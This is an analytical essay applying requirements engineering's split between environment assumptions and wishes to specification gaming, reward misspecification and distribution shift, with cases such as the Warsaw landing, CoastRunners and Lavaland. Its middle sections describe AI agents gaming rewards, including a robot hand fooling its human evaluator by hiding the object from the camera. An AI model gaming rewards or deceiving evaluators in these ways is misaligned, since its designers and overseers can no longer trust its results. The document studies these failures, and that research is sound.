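# Specification gaming and distribution shift as violated assumptions about the world

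## Descriptions of the world and statements of what is wanted

Specification gaming and failure under distribution shift are two ways an AI system can do well on the measure used to train it without bringing about what its designers wanted. In specification gaming, the system satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. Under distribution shift, a system that worked in training meets situations unlike the ones it trained on and may go wrong there. Researchers mostly describe both as problems with objectives or with learning. Another description comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for and what it has to do. The field distinguishes indicative statements, which describe how the environment is regardless of what the system does, from optative statements, which describe what people want the system to bring about.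 A design can fail because someone wrote down the wrong optative statement or because someone relied on an indicative statement that turned out to be false.

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave gave the distinction its standard form in software. Zave recalls that they were both puzzled by basic matters such as control and the meaning of refinement, and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood these better. Their work led to the 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". In 2000, with Carl and Elsa Gunter, they condensed it into a short "reference model", which is still taught in university courses.

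### The machine and its environment

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) begins by dividing the world into the machine and the environment. The machine is what the developers build, which is one or more computers with software that makes them behave in a certain way. The environment is the part of the world that the machine will interact with, and in which people will observe and judge its effects. For a lift controller, the environment includes the floors, the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. The division depends on what is being built, so for someone writing an operating system kernel, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment.

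The machine and its environment interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. Switching on the lift motor is a shared event that the machine controls, and a floor sensor being on is a shared state that the environment controls. A passenger giving up waiting and walking off is a private event of the environment, to which the machine has no access.

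A requirement, in this vocabulary, is a condition in the environment that people want to hold once the system is running. Most requirements concern private phenomena. Passengers want the car to come to their floor and stop there, but the position of the car is not something the machine shares. So how can the machine secure it? Jackson's answer is that the environment has properties of its own, which connect the things the machine can touch to the things people care about. He lists some for the lift:

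- If the motor goes on with its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can only move vertically in the shaft, from one floor to the next.
- The up-sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor position and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car halts after a further 8 inches.

Given these, the controller's job is easy. It sets the polarity, starts the motor, and stops it when the sensor at the right floor comes on. This happens when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car then runs on for 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

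The four listed properties are in the indicative mood, and "the car should stop at the floor" is in the optative, the grammatical mood for wishes. Both kinds of statement describe the environment as it will be when the machine is in operation, and Jackson warns against reading the difference in mood as a difference between present and future. The environment guarantees the indicative properties by itself, while the machine has to guarantee the optative ones.

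Mixing facts about the world with wishes causes practical problems. As van Lamsweerde points out in *From Worlds to Machines*, a customer and a developer can negotiate a wish, weaken it or look for an alternative, but they can do none of that with a fact. He also sorts facts by how far anyone should trust them. A domain property, such as a law of physics, always holds, while a domain hypothesis may not. His example of a hypothesis is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. An expectation is a behaviour that designers count on from people or devices they cannot control, for instance that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. Designs rely on all three, so the term "environment assumption" can cover any statement of how the environment is that a design relies on, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

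### How a specification can hold while the requirement fails

Requirements engineers use "specification" in a narrow sense. It is an optative statement about shared phenomena only, and so it tells a programmer what the machine must do at its boundary with the environment, with no need to know anything about lifts. Three kinds of statement then fit together in one relation:

W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the environment assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. (Jackson writes E for the environment, and others write D for domain knowledge.) The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who grants W and S can deduce R without knowing anything more about the environment. Jackson insists that this is an entailment and not an implication. The implication "if W and S, then R" would be another claim about the environment that someone would have to check. With an entailment, W already contains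 every factual claim the argument needs, so people can inspect them all there.

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of course slides, gives the example of a traffic light. S is that the light never shows green in two crossing directions at once, and R is that crossing traffic does not collide. S does not entail R, because a light cannot physically stop a car. To conclude R, we also need a W stating that drivers obey signals and that cars work. The slides suggest that an engineer could avoid relying on drivers by using steel walls that pop up on red, but this still assumes working hardware and a power supply. Designers can replace one assumption with another, but they cannot eliminate W.

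An entailment rules out only the case where W and S are true and R is false. If W is false, the machine can satisfy S completely, and R may hold by luck or fail. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes a door lock that opens when someone enters a valid password. The requirement is that only authorized people get in. The specification ensures this on the assumption that authorized people can remember their passwords and will keep them to themselves. That assumption is roughly true in an office, but false in a care home for the elderly where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. There, the same lock running the same program no longer meets the requirement, and testing the program against S would not reveal the fault.

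A system can therefore disappoint for several reasons. Easterbrook separates four checks: whether the program satisfies its specification, whether the specification satisfies the requirements given the stated domain properties, whether the developers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant domain properties. Jackson's example of a failure at the first check is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with programming errors. He is more interested in cases where the software meets its specification and the result is still a disaster.

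One important complication with learning systems is that the machine can change its own environment. Jackson observes that installing a system nearly always does this, and that the effects on things like traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. W has to describe the changed environment, so a bad prediction puts a false statement into W even if the statement was true when it was written.

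W and R are also made of words, and somebody has to specify what the words refer to. Jackson asks for a "designation" of each basic term, a rule for recognizing the thing in the world. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator registered whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson blames the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut". One could also say that the panel relied on a false assumption, that the state of the current matches the state of the valve. Both descriptions fit, and the next case raises the same choice between them.

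### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in heavy rain and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one crew member and one passenger died. The pilots had tried to slow the aircraft with reverse thrust, in which the engines push against the direction of travel, but the aircraft's systems blocked it for several seconds. The lock-out existed because reverse thrust in flight is catastrophic. According to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, the inquiry found that the braking software had operated according to its specification.

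Godfrey and his co-authors credit Jackson with the analysis that has become standard in teaching. They set it out, without naming the flight, in four statements:

- R: the aircraft may engage reverse thrust if and only if it is moving on the runway.
- W1: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- W2: the sensors send wheel pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
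- S: the software permits reverse thrust if and only if it receives wheel pulses.

By S, reverse thrust is available exactly when there are pulses. By W2, there are pulses exactly when the wheels turn. By W1, the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. So reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, which is R. But if there is a film of water on the runway, the tyres can slide over it without turning, which pilots call aquaplaning or hydroplaning. The aircraft is then moving on the runway, but the wheels are still, so no pulses arrive and the software does not allow reverse thrust. S and W2 still hold, but R fails because W1 is false.

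When it aquaplanes, the aircraft fails to meet the half of R that requires reverse thrust to be available whenever it is moving on the runway. Aquaplaning does not affect the other half, "only if it is moving on the runway", which guards against reverse thrust in the air. A team that had written down only this safety half would have to conclude that no requirement had failed, even though the aircraft ended up behind an embankment. The mistake would then be an incomplete statement of what the team wanted.

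The official accident report, which Peter Ladkin transcribed for the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes different logic. On the A320 the reversers deployed only when the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg, whatever the wheel speed. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to destroy its lift, required either the same compression on both legs or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both. The wheel brakes followed a separate rule that depended on wheel speed.

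The crew kept their speed high because they expected windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They also had a strong tailwind. The pilot banked right against the crosswind, so the right leg touched down first, at 15:33:48, 770 metres past the start of a 2,800-metre runway. The crew set the reversers to full at 15:33:52, but the reversers did not respond. The left leg touched down at 15:33:57, about 410 metres further on. The spoilers were fully out two seconds after that, the wheel brakes began to work after about four seconds, and the reversers reached full power after five. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

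The assumption that failed in the reverser logic was something like "when the aircraft is on the runway, both legs carry its weight". The bank kept one leg up, and at that speed the wings still produced enough lift to keep the load off it. Water also contributed, though accounts differ on how much. The investigating commission found that aquaplaning weakened the braking during the rollout. According to another account on the University of Bielefeld site, the flooded runway and the light load on the wheels kept the tyres from spinning up to the speed the brakes needed. The classroom version wrongly applies the brakes' wheel-speed condition to the reversers, but it is still true that the reverser logic worked as designed and that its signals failed to reflect the aircraft's actual state.

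The report complicates this lesson in two ways. First, whether W was false during those nine seconds depends on the recognition rule for "on the runway", a phrase that seems too plain to need one. One leg was down and the other was in the air, though the commission thought that the bounce of the right leg gave the crew a false impression that both were in contact. Second, the commission named the crew's decisions, not the lock-out, as the cause. The crew landed too fast, too far along the runway and with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, when they could still have gone around for another attempt. The commission added that design features of the aircraft and gaps in the operations manual had affected what the crew did. To account for the crew's conduct, W could include the expectation, in van Lamsweerde's sense, that pilots will land within limits. The formula would then cover the accident,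 but W could be extended in the same way to cover almost anything that goes wrong.

Godfrey and his colleagues list three ways to repair an argument that fails: strengthen S, strengthen W or weaken R. In the runway case, they conclude that W1 was wrong, and also that the error lay in the step from the requirement to the specification. Both can be true, since whoever wrote S relied on W1, but a repair team would turn to a different document depending on which conclusion it followed.

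### Terms from reinforcement learning

The slides end with the remark that S is informal too for learned machines. Designers choose an objective and a training process, which together produce the system's behaviour, but nobody writes out what the system must do at its boundary. How far W, S ⊢ R applies to such systems is debatable, and discussing it requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

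The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(x′ | x, a), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P(x′ | x, a) is the probability of reaching state x′ after taking action a in state x. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

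A reward function r(x, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state x. Designers write the function, or train a model to compute it, so that what they want gets higher numbers. The reward used in training is called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from the outcome the designers intend.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ)].

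A hypothetical cleaning robot illustrates the remaining terms. Its owners want clean floors, and its designers reward it for each gram of dust that enters its bag.

Reward misspecification occurs when optimizing a proxy reward fails to bring about the intended outcome. For example, designers might reward a robot vacuum for the amount of dust it collects, because collecting dust usually makes floors cleaner. If the policy that collects the most dust leaves the floors dirty, the designers have misspecified the reward.

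Specification gaming, which many authors call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without the intended outcome. For example, a vacuuming robot rewarded for collecting dust might repeatedly empty its bag onto the floor and suck the dust up again. AI researchers use "specification" here to mean the whole task set-up, including the reward and often the simulator, whereas in requirements engineering it means only what the machine must do at its boundary.

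Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it encounters in use. For example, a robot might train in flats with bare floors and then work in a carpeted house. The shift is defined by the situations alone, so it need not do any harm; a good policy may also work well on carpet.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Suppose that in every training flat the dust lay along the walls, and a cleaning robot learned to follow walls. In a hall with dust in the middle, it steers around the edge and avoids the furniture but cleans nothing. Its abilities carried over to the hall, but its goal was never the one its designers intended. The reward function could have been faultless, since following walls and collecting dust earned the same reward in the training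 flats.

### The question

The failure of the robot that empties its own bag can be described in three ways. Its designers may have relied on a false statement about the world, that dust enters the bag only by leaving the floor for good. They may have been right about the world but asked for the wrong thing, because nobody wanted dust in a bag. Or the statement may have been true of every robot anyone had watched, and become false only when training pushed a policy hard enough to find the way around it. The robot that follows walls suggests a fourth diagnosis, that the system learned the wrong goal from an acceptable reward. The question is whether reward misspecification, specification gaming and failure under distribution shift are best understood as the result of false, unstated indicative assumptions behind a training objective, or whether one of the rival accounts explains them better.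 Since Warsaw shows that more than one of these descriptions can fit a single failure, an answer has to include a way to tell them apart. It also has to show what designers would do differently if they wrote down what they assume about the world separately from what they want.

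## The case that these failures come from false assumptions about the environment

Jackson's relation W, S ⊢ R describes machines that somebody programs. In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward and run a training process, and the behaviour comes out of that. To ask whether a failure came from a false W, we first need a version of the relation with a place for the reward and the training. The version below is an adaptation, and neither Jackson nor any of the AI researchers discussed here proposed it:

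W, L, Opt(r) ⊢ R

W still stands for the environment assumptions and R for the requirement. Opt(r) means that the designers train a policy to maximize the proxy reward r. L stands for the learner assumptions, which are about what training will produce, for instance that it will find a policy whose reward is close to the highest available. If W, L and Opt(r) are all true, then R should follow.

A cleaning robot earns reward for each gram of dust that enters its bag. R is that the floors are clean. L is that training finds a policy that collects nearly as much dust as any policy could. W is that the flat contains a fixed amount of dust, and that dust entering the bag has left the floor for good. If L and W are true, the robot removes nearly all the dust, so R is true too. But if the robot can empty its bag onto the floor and suck up the same dust again, W is false. L is still true, because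 a robot that does this collects more dust than one that cleans normally.

Opt(r) takes the place of S, but a reward is not a specification in Jackson's sense, because building the machine from it requires knowing more about the environment. The policy that earns the most reward depends on the transition probabilities, so the same reward can favour different behaviours in different environments. Although nobody wrote the trained policy, it is closer to a specification because it determines what the machine does in every state.

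Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the original relation to machine learning more directly. They keep S for the system's behaviour and note that it is often underspecified because the system learns it from data. In their version, an unexpected policy is a faulty S. If we instead split S into r and L, we can see what the designers were relying on when they chose the reward, before any policy existed.

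*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses "specification" in the AI researchers' broad sense and counts even the training algorithm as part of it. It defines misspecification as a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. On that definition a false W is one kind of misspecification, so "the specification was wrong" and "an assumption was false" are competing explanations only if the first means that r was wrong.

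### Assumptions that never occurred to the designer

The best-known statement of the false-assumption view is *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). It discusses a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and her co-authors trace this failure to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. They argue that designers could make the same kind of mistake about the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. For example, someone building a traffic-optimization system might wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. Such assumptions need not be explicit. More likely, they concern details that "simply never occurred to the designer", which the paper expects to happen more often as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every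 detail.

An environment assumption, as defined earlier, is a statement that a design relies on, so a design can have assumptions that nobody has thought about. The robot's designers probably had no opinion on whether hooked legs can slide, but a statement about this is still an assumption if the argument for R fails without it. Finding such assumptions requires reconstructing that argument, because asking the designers what they believed would not reveal them.

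Krakovna and colleagues do not think that false assumptions explain everything. They list "at least three challenges":

- capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function
- avoiding mistakes in implicit assumptions about the domain, or designing agents that correct such mistakes instead of exploiting them
- avoiding reward tampering

Only the second is directly about false assumptions. The third is arguably a special case, because they introduce reward tampering as the failure of a common assumption, that an agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. The first is harder to explain as a false assumption. They also attribute one famous failure, a boat-racing agent's, to the design of the reward, and another, a grasping robot's, to human feedback. Anyone who thinks that false assumptions explain all specification gaming needs to show that these cases fit too.

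### CoastRunners

The boat-racing agent appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people think the aim of the game, CoastRunners, is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward, assuming it "would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race".

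The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

The missing statement could be:

W: No boat can score more by circling in one part of the course than by finishing it.

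If a circuit of the lagoon takes τ seconds and earns c points, a boat that circles for a whole run of H seconds earns about cH/τ points. The designers needed this to be less than P, the number of points a boat earns by finishing normally, for every circuit a boat could make. If targets stayed down once hit, a second lap would earn nothing and the condition would be much easier to meet. None of these quantities depends on what the designers wanted. Someone could have estimated them before training from the positions of the targets and the time they took to come back.

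That is a good argument for the false-assumption reading, but the post treats the case as a misspecified reward. It proposes imitating human players, adding human feedback, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. These remedies all change where the objective comes from, and none involves checking facts about the track.

Krakovna and her co-authors are more specific about what was wrong with the reward. They class the points for targets as reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best, but one form of it never does. As *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the optimal policy stays the same if the added reward for moving from state x to state x′ is

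F(x, a, x′) = γφ(x′) − φ(x)

where φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. In a boat race, φ could be the distance covered along the course. When we add up these rewards over a run of T steps, discounting each one, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀφ(x_T) − φ(x₀). The total depends on where the boat starts and where it ends up, and when. Without discounting, a boat that goes round in a circle gains exactly nothing from the shaping.

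With this kind of shaping, it would not matter whether the targets came back, so the design would no longer rely on W. Changing the reward can therefore have the same effect as correcting the assumption. However, the guarantee holds only if some other part of the reward already favours finishing, and the game's score did not directly reward progress. The designers would have had to add that part, which suggests that the objective was also missing something.

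### Shields that grow back

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, many from the researchers involved. One concerns the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which two armies fight and a separate agent controls each unit on one side. To help the agents learn, the designers rewarded them for damage to enemy units, measured in lost hit points or shield points. But units of one race in the game, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, reports that the trained policies repeatedly let these units recover when they could have eliminated them, and then damaged them again.

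W: Enemy units do not recover from damage.

If this were true, the reward would have worked well. Suppose the enemy army starts with A hit points and shield points in total. Without regeneration, the agents can do at most A points of damage, and they can reach A only by destroying every unit, so maximizing damage would require winning the battle. With regeneration, the only limit on total damage is how long the battle lasts.

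The StarCraft case supports the false-assumption reading better than CoastRunners does. Regeneration is an ordinary fact about the game, and the missing statement is not about scores or goals. The reward is also clearly connected to victory against enemies that cannot regenerate, so it is hard to call it a bad measure in general. Nobody wanted damage itself, but without regeneration, rewarding damage instead of victory would have done little harm.

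### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects without writing a reward function. Every so often, a person watched two video clips of the hand and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the system inferred a reward from these choices. The person saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and the system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

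W: If the hand appears in the video to be holding the object, it is holding it.

This resembles the assumption in the classroom version of the Warsaw landing that the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning. The human evaluator is in effect a sensor, reporting on a state of the world that the training process cannot observe directly. If either gives a false report, everything downstream can still work as designed.

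The research team, in an account that Dharna and colleagues quote, said they solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The cues made the missing statement closer to true, without any change to what the team wanted or what they asked the evaluators.

Krakovna and her co-authors would say that the reward model, the learned function used in place of a person's judgement, failed to capture the designer's preferences. That is correct, since the model rewarded the appearance of grasping. But calling the learned objective wrong only describes the result, and the false assumption is needed to explain how the model came to learn it.

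### Judging a reward together with its environment

Dharna and colleagues, Krakovna among them, draw a general lesson from CoastRunners. They ask whether the agent would have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon, and answer "Likely not". They conclude that one cannot analyse a reward function alone and has to consider the whole environment. They report no experiment with a modified track, so their answer is a judgement, though a plausible one. But the agent would probably not have circled on the original track either if the reward had been for finishing. The example therefore supports the conclusion that the reward and the environment did not fit each other, but it leaves open which of them the designers got wrong.

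*AI Finds A Way* divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment allows something it should not, and describes the distinction as fuzzy. Another StarCraft failure illustrates this. In early experiments without shaping, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. The false assumption was that the agents being trained would control their units throughout the battle. The paper classifies this as an environmental weakness because the designers fixed it by changing the boundary logic. If they had instead penalized agents for the handover, the paper would have classified it as a flaw in the reward.

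Several other cases in the collection have missing statements that are just as plain:

- Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. It produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The design relied on the circuit being the only possible source of a steady signal.
- Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing *Pokemon Red* for reaching screens unlike those it had seen before. It stayed near some animated water and flowers. The design relied on the screen changing substantially only when the player went somewhere new.
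- An agent playing the dungeon game *NetHack* had to find a character called the Oracle. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters on the screen change appearance at random, and waited until one looked like the Oracle. The design relied on anything that looked like the Oracle being the Oracle.

Other statements in the collection are assumptions only in a looser sense. In one experiment, a learned controller stabilized the plasma in a fusion reactor with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do it again, and the team removed those coils from the controller's options. Dharna and colleagues conclude that the worst safety failures often come from "the foundational assumptions we forget to codify", such as the assumption that a machine should not operate at its physical breaking point.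 The word "should" makes this an optative statement, which expresses what people want to be true. The physicists knew the relevant facts about the coils, but nobody had written down a requirement to spare the machine.

The paper also notes that designers often expect a model to approach a task roughly as a human would. This is a learner assumption, and it offers another account of CoastRunners. If the designers relied on the agent racing the way people race, they needed only a weaker W, namely that among boats raced that way, a higher score goes with getting further round the course. This W may well be true, in which case the false statement was in L. The designers wrote down neither W nor L, so we cannot tell from the record which version they relied on.

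The choice matters more as training improves. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way around the intended task that a weaker one would miss. A false W can therefore be harmless for years. The hallucination trick was always possible in the *NetHack* task, but earlier algorithms tested on it had not found the trick.

### All such failures, or many of them?

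The strong version of the false-assumption view is that every case of reward misspecification, specification gaming and harmful failure under distribution shift results from a false assumption about the environment. The weak version is that many cases do.

The weak thesis has plenty of support. Krakovna and colleagues hold at most this version, and so do Dharna and colleagues, who describe reward hacking as a result of objectives interacting with features of the environment, the agent's observations and its available actions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) traces reward hacking by deployed agents to several factors and concentrates on two: agents work in open-ended environments full of tools and files they can exploit, and their instructions are ambiguous about what is permitted. The second factor is a gap in the statement of what people want.

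Bennaceur and colleagues extend the weak thesis to distribution shift. They say that learned behaviour depends implicitly on assumptions about the training distribution and the environment where the system is used, and that failures often arise because these assumptions are false, vague or out of date. They tested an automated braking system in a driving simulator, varying the pedestrians and the weather, and found that the car sometimes failed to brake properly for children or in bad weather. They acknowledge that such failures may instead come from vague or unrealistic requirements, or from a system that does not implement its requirements adequately.

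None of these works defends the strong thesis outright. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) comes closest, calling a reward misspecified when it would work in the designer's model of the task but fails in the real one. However, the paper also allows for wrong beliefs about which policy the agent will choose, and these belong in L.

Designers choose a proxy reward because they expect that optimizing it will bring about what they want. That expectation is indicative because it is a claim about what will happen, and it is false if optimizing the reward does not bring about what they want. By this argument, every case of reward misspecification would involve a false indicative statement.

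The argument proves too little. Its false statement, "a policy that maximizes r will bring about R", merely restates the failure, and is as much about the learner and the reward as about the environment. Jackson rightly kept claims of this form out of W, because W should contain the particular facts from which R follows. The strong thesis is informative only if each failure involves a false statement about the environment that somebody could check without knowing what the designers wanted, such as "Enemy units do not recover from damage".

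The argument's first premise is also doubtful, because designers often use a proxy they know to be poor. The goal in *NetHack* is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but this happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for doing it learns nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Their designers may never have believed that a high score would lead to the amulet. The designs still arguably relied on a false statement, but writing it down would not have told the designers anything new.

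In other cases it is hard to find a false assumption that explains the failure. A robot that was supposed to stack one Lego block on another was rewarded for the height of the first block's underside, and it earned the reward by flipping that block over. Its designers presumably knew that blocks can turn upside down.

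## Formal accounts that compare the designer's model with the real task

To tell whether a false belief explains a case like the block-stacking robot, we need to state precisely what the designer believed and check whether a reward that suits those beliefs also suits the world. Inverse reward design and Expectation Alignment both attempt this mathematically. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment she wrote it for. Expectation Alignment compares what a reward would lead to in the designer's model of the task with what it leads to in the real task.

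### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. The robot is then deployed somewhere that has lava. Alice never thought of lava and put no penalty on it, so a robot that maximizes her reward may drive straight across it.

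Alice tested the robot where there was no lava, so a reward that penalized lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour there as the reward she wrote. Someone who knew this would not conclude that she is indifferent to lava. Inverse reward design turns this inference into a calculation. Its main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by what they really want.

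Let ξ be a trajectory, meaning one complete run of the robot, and let φ(ξ) list its features, such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses. The reward for the run is wᵀφ(ξ), the sum of the features after multiplying each by its weight. (The weights w are unrelated to the environment assumptions W.) Alice writes the weights w̃ for a training environment M̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of a robot that optimizes w̃ in M̃. If her true weights are w, the probability that she writes w̃ is

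P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

The term wᵀφ̃ measures how good the resulting behaviour is by her true weights. The number β measures her skill at writing rewards. If β is 0 she picks one at random, and if it is large she nearly always picks one of the best. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights:

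P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone has seen what Alice wrote, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the probability afterwards.

To illustrate the formula, suppose Alice could write only two rewards. Reward A leads to a training route with no grass, and reward B leads to one that differs only in crossing three cells of grass. Her true weight on grass is either −1 or +1, with equal prior probability, and β is 1. If the weight is −1, she writes A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95 percent. If it is +1, she writes A only about 5 percent of the time. So when she writes A, the probability that she dislikes grass rises from 50 to about 95 percent.

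Neither training route crosses lava, so Alice's lava weight adds nothing to wᵀφ̃ for either reward and does not affect Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. Even if Alice wrote "lava: 0", the robot would learn nothing from the zero, because any other number would have worked equally well in training.

A robot that knows the lava weight is uncertain may still cross the lava if it maximizes expected reward. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, the direct route crosses one lava cell, and a detour reduces the reward by 2. The average lava weight is 0, so the robot takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward. The worst case is −10 for the direct route and −2 for the detour,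 so the robot takes the detour. The same rule would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, a limitation they acknowledge.

The experiments use a gridworld, a simulated map of square cells, called Lavaland. The training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps are 5 percent lava. With features that identify each terrain, the method avoided lava that a robot following the written reward would cross. It also helped in a version meant to represent reward hacking, where two sensors give matching readings in training but differ on certain test cells, which one reads as target and the other as grass. The robot went to a cell that both sensors read as target.

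In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain label, and no feature stood for lava. The method still avoided lava when the written reward was a linear function of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could easily mistake a lava cell for the target. The formula also needs a prior that gives some weight to a reward close to the true one.

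The lava example fits the false-assumption view well. Alice's wishes stayed the same and her reward worked where she tested it, but she wrongly assumed that the robot would meet only grass, dirt and its target. The method produces a distribution over what Alice wants rather than correcting that assumption, and it needs only a record of the situations she had in mind.

Inverse reward design assumes an accurate record of the designer's model, M̃. The formal definition makes M̃ the world in which the designer believes the robot will work, but the experiments use the training map. Suppose the training map did contain lava, but Alice mistook it for red clay and wrote a reward that sent the robot over it. Given the real map, the formula would wrongly count the crossing as evidence that she does not mind lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, also assumes we know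 the set of rewards the designer could have chosen from and the algorithm that turns a reward into behaviour.

More training environments would not necessarily help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to a designer who writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and treats each reward as another observation of what she wants. Using several environments makes it more likely that at least one contains lava, but it doesn't help if the designer misunderstands lava in all of them.

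### Expectation Alignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan allow for such mistakes with two models of the task. They define a domain as a Markov decision process without its reward. D^H is the domain as the reward designer believes it to be, and D^R is the domain in which the robot operates. The two domains have the same states and starting point, but may differ in what the robot can do and where its actions lead.

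A separate expectation set, E^H, represents what the person wants. Each expectation constrains how often the robot visits certain states, with later visits counting for less. "Stay out of the puddle" means a frequency of zero for the puddle states, and "reach the goal" means a frequency above zero for the goal. Jackson's terms for D^H and E^H would be indicative and optative, respectively.

The person also needs some idea of what the robot will do with a reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan represent this by a planning function P^H, which takes a domain and a reward and returns the policies that the person thinks the robot might choose. Two definitions follow:

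- A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy that P^H returns for it in D^H meets every expectation in E^H.
- A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal for it in D^R violates at least one expectation there. (This is their Definition 5.)

For example, a person might reward a robot for reaching a door by the shortest route, believing that this route goes around a flower bed. If the shortest route goes through the flower bed, the reward is human-sufficient but misspecified.

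### The theorem about two switches

According to Theorem 1 in the paper, a better choice of reward cannot always solve the problem, because there are domains D^H and D^R and an expectation set E^H for which every human-sufficient reward is misspecified.

The proof needs only three states. The robot starts in front of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing more after pressing either. The person wants the robot to reach the safe state. She believes switch 1 leads there, but switch 2 does.

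In this paper, a reward depends on a state and the action taken in it. If the end states allow no actions, a reward consists of two numbers, r₁ for pressing switch 1 and r₂ for pressing switch 2.

Suppose P^H returns all the optimal policies. For the reward to be human-sufficient, r₁ must be greater than r₂. Otherwise, pressing switch 2 would be optimal, and that leads to the unsafe state in D^H. But if r₁ is greater than r₂, the robot will also press switch 1 in D^R, where doing so leads to the unsafe state. So the reward is misspecified.

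The theorem also covers a person who expects only some of the optimal policies. She might accept a tie, r₁ = r₂, because she expects the robot to press switch 1. But with a tie, pressing switch 1 is still optimal in D^R, and one bad optimal policy is enough for misspecification.

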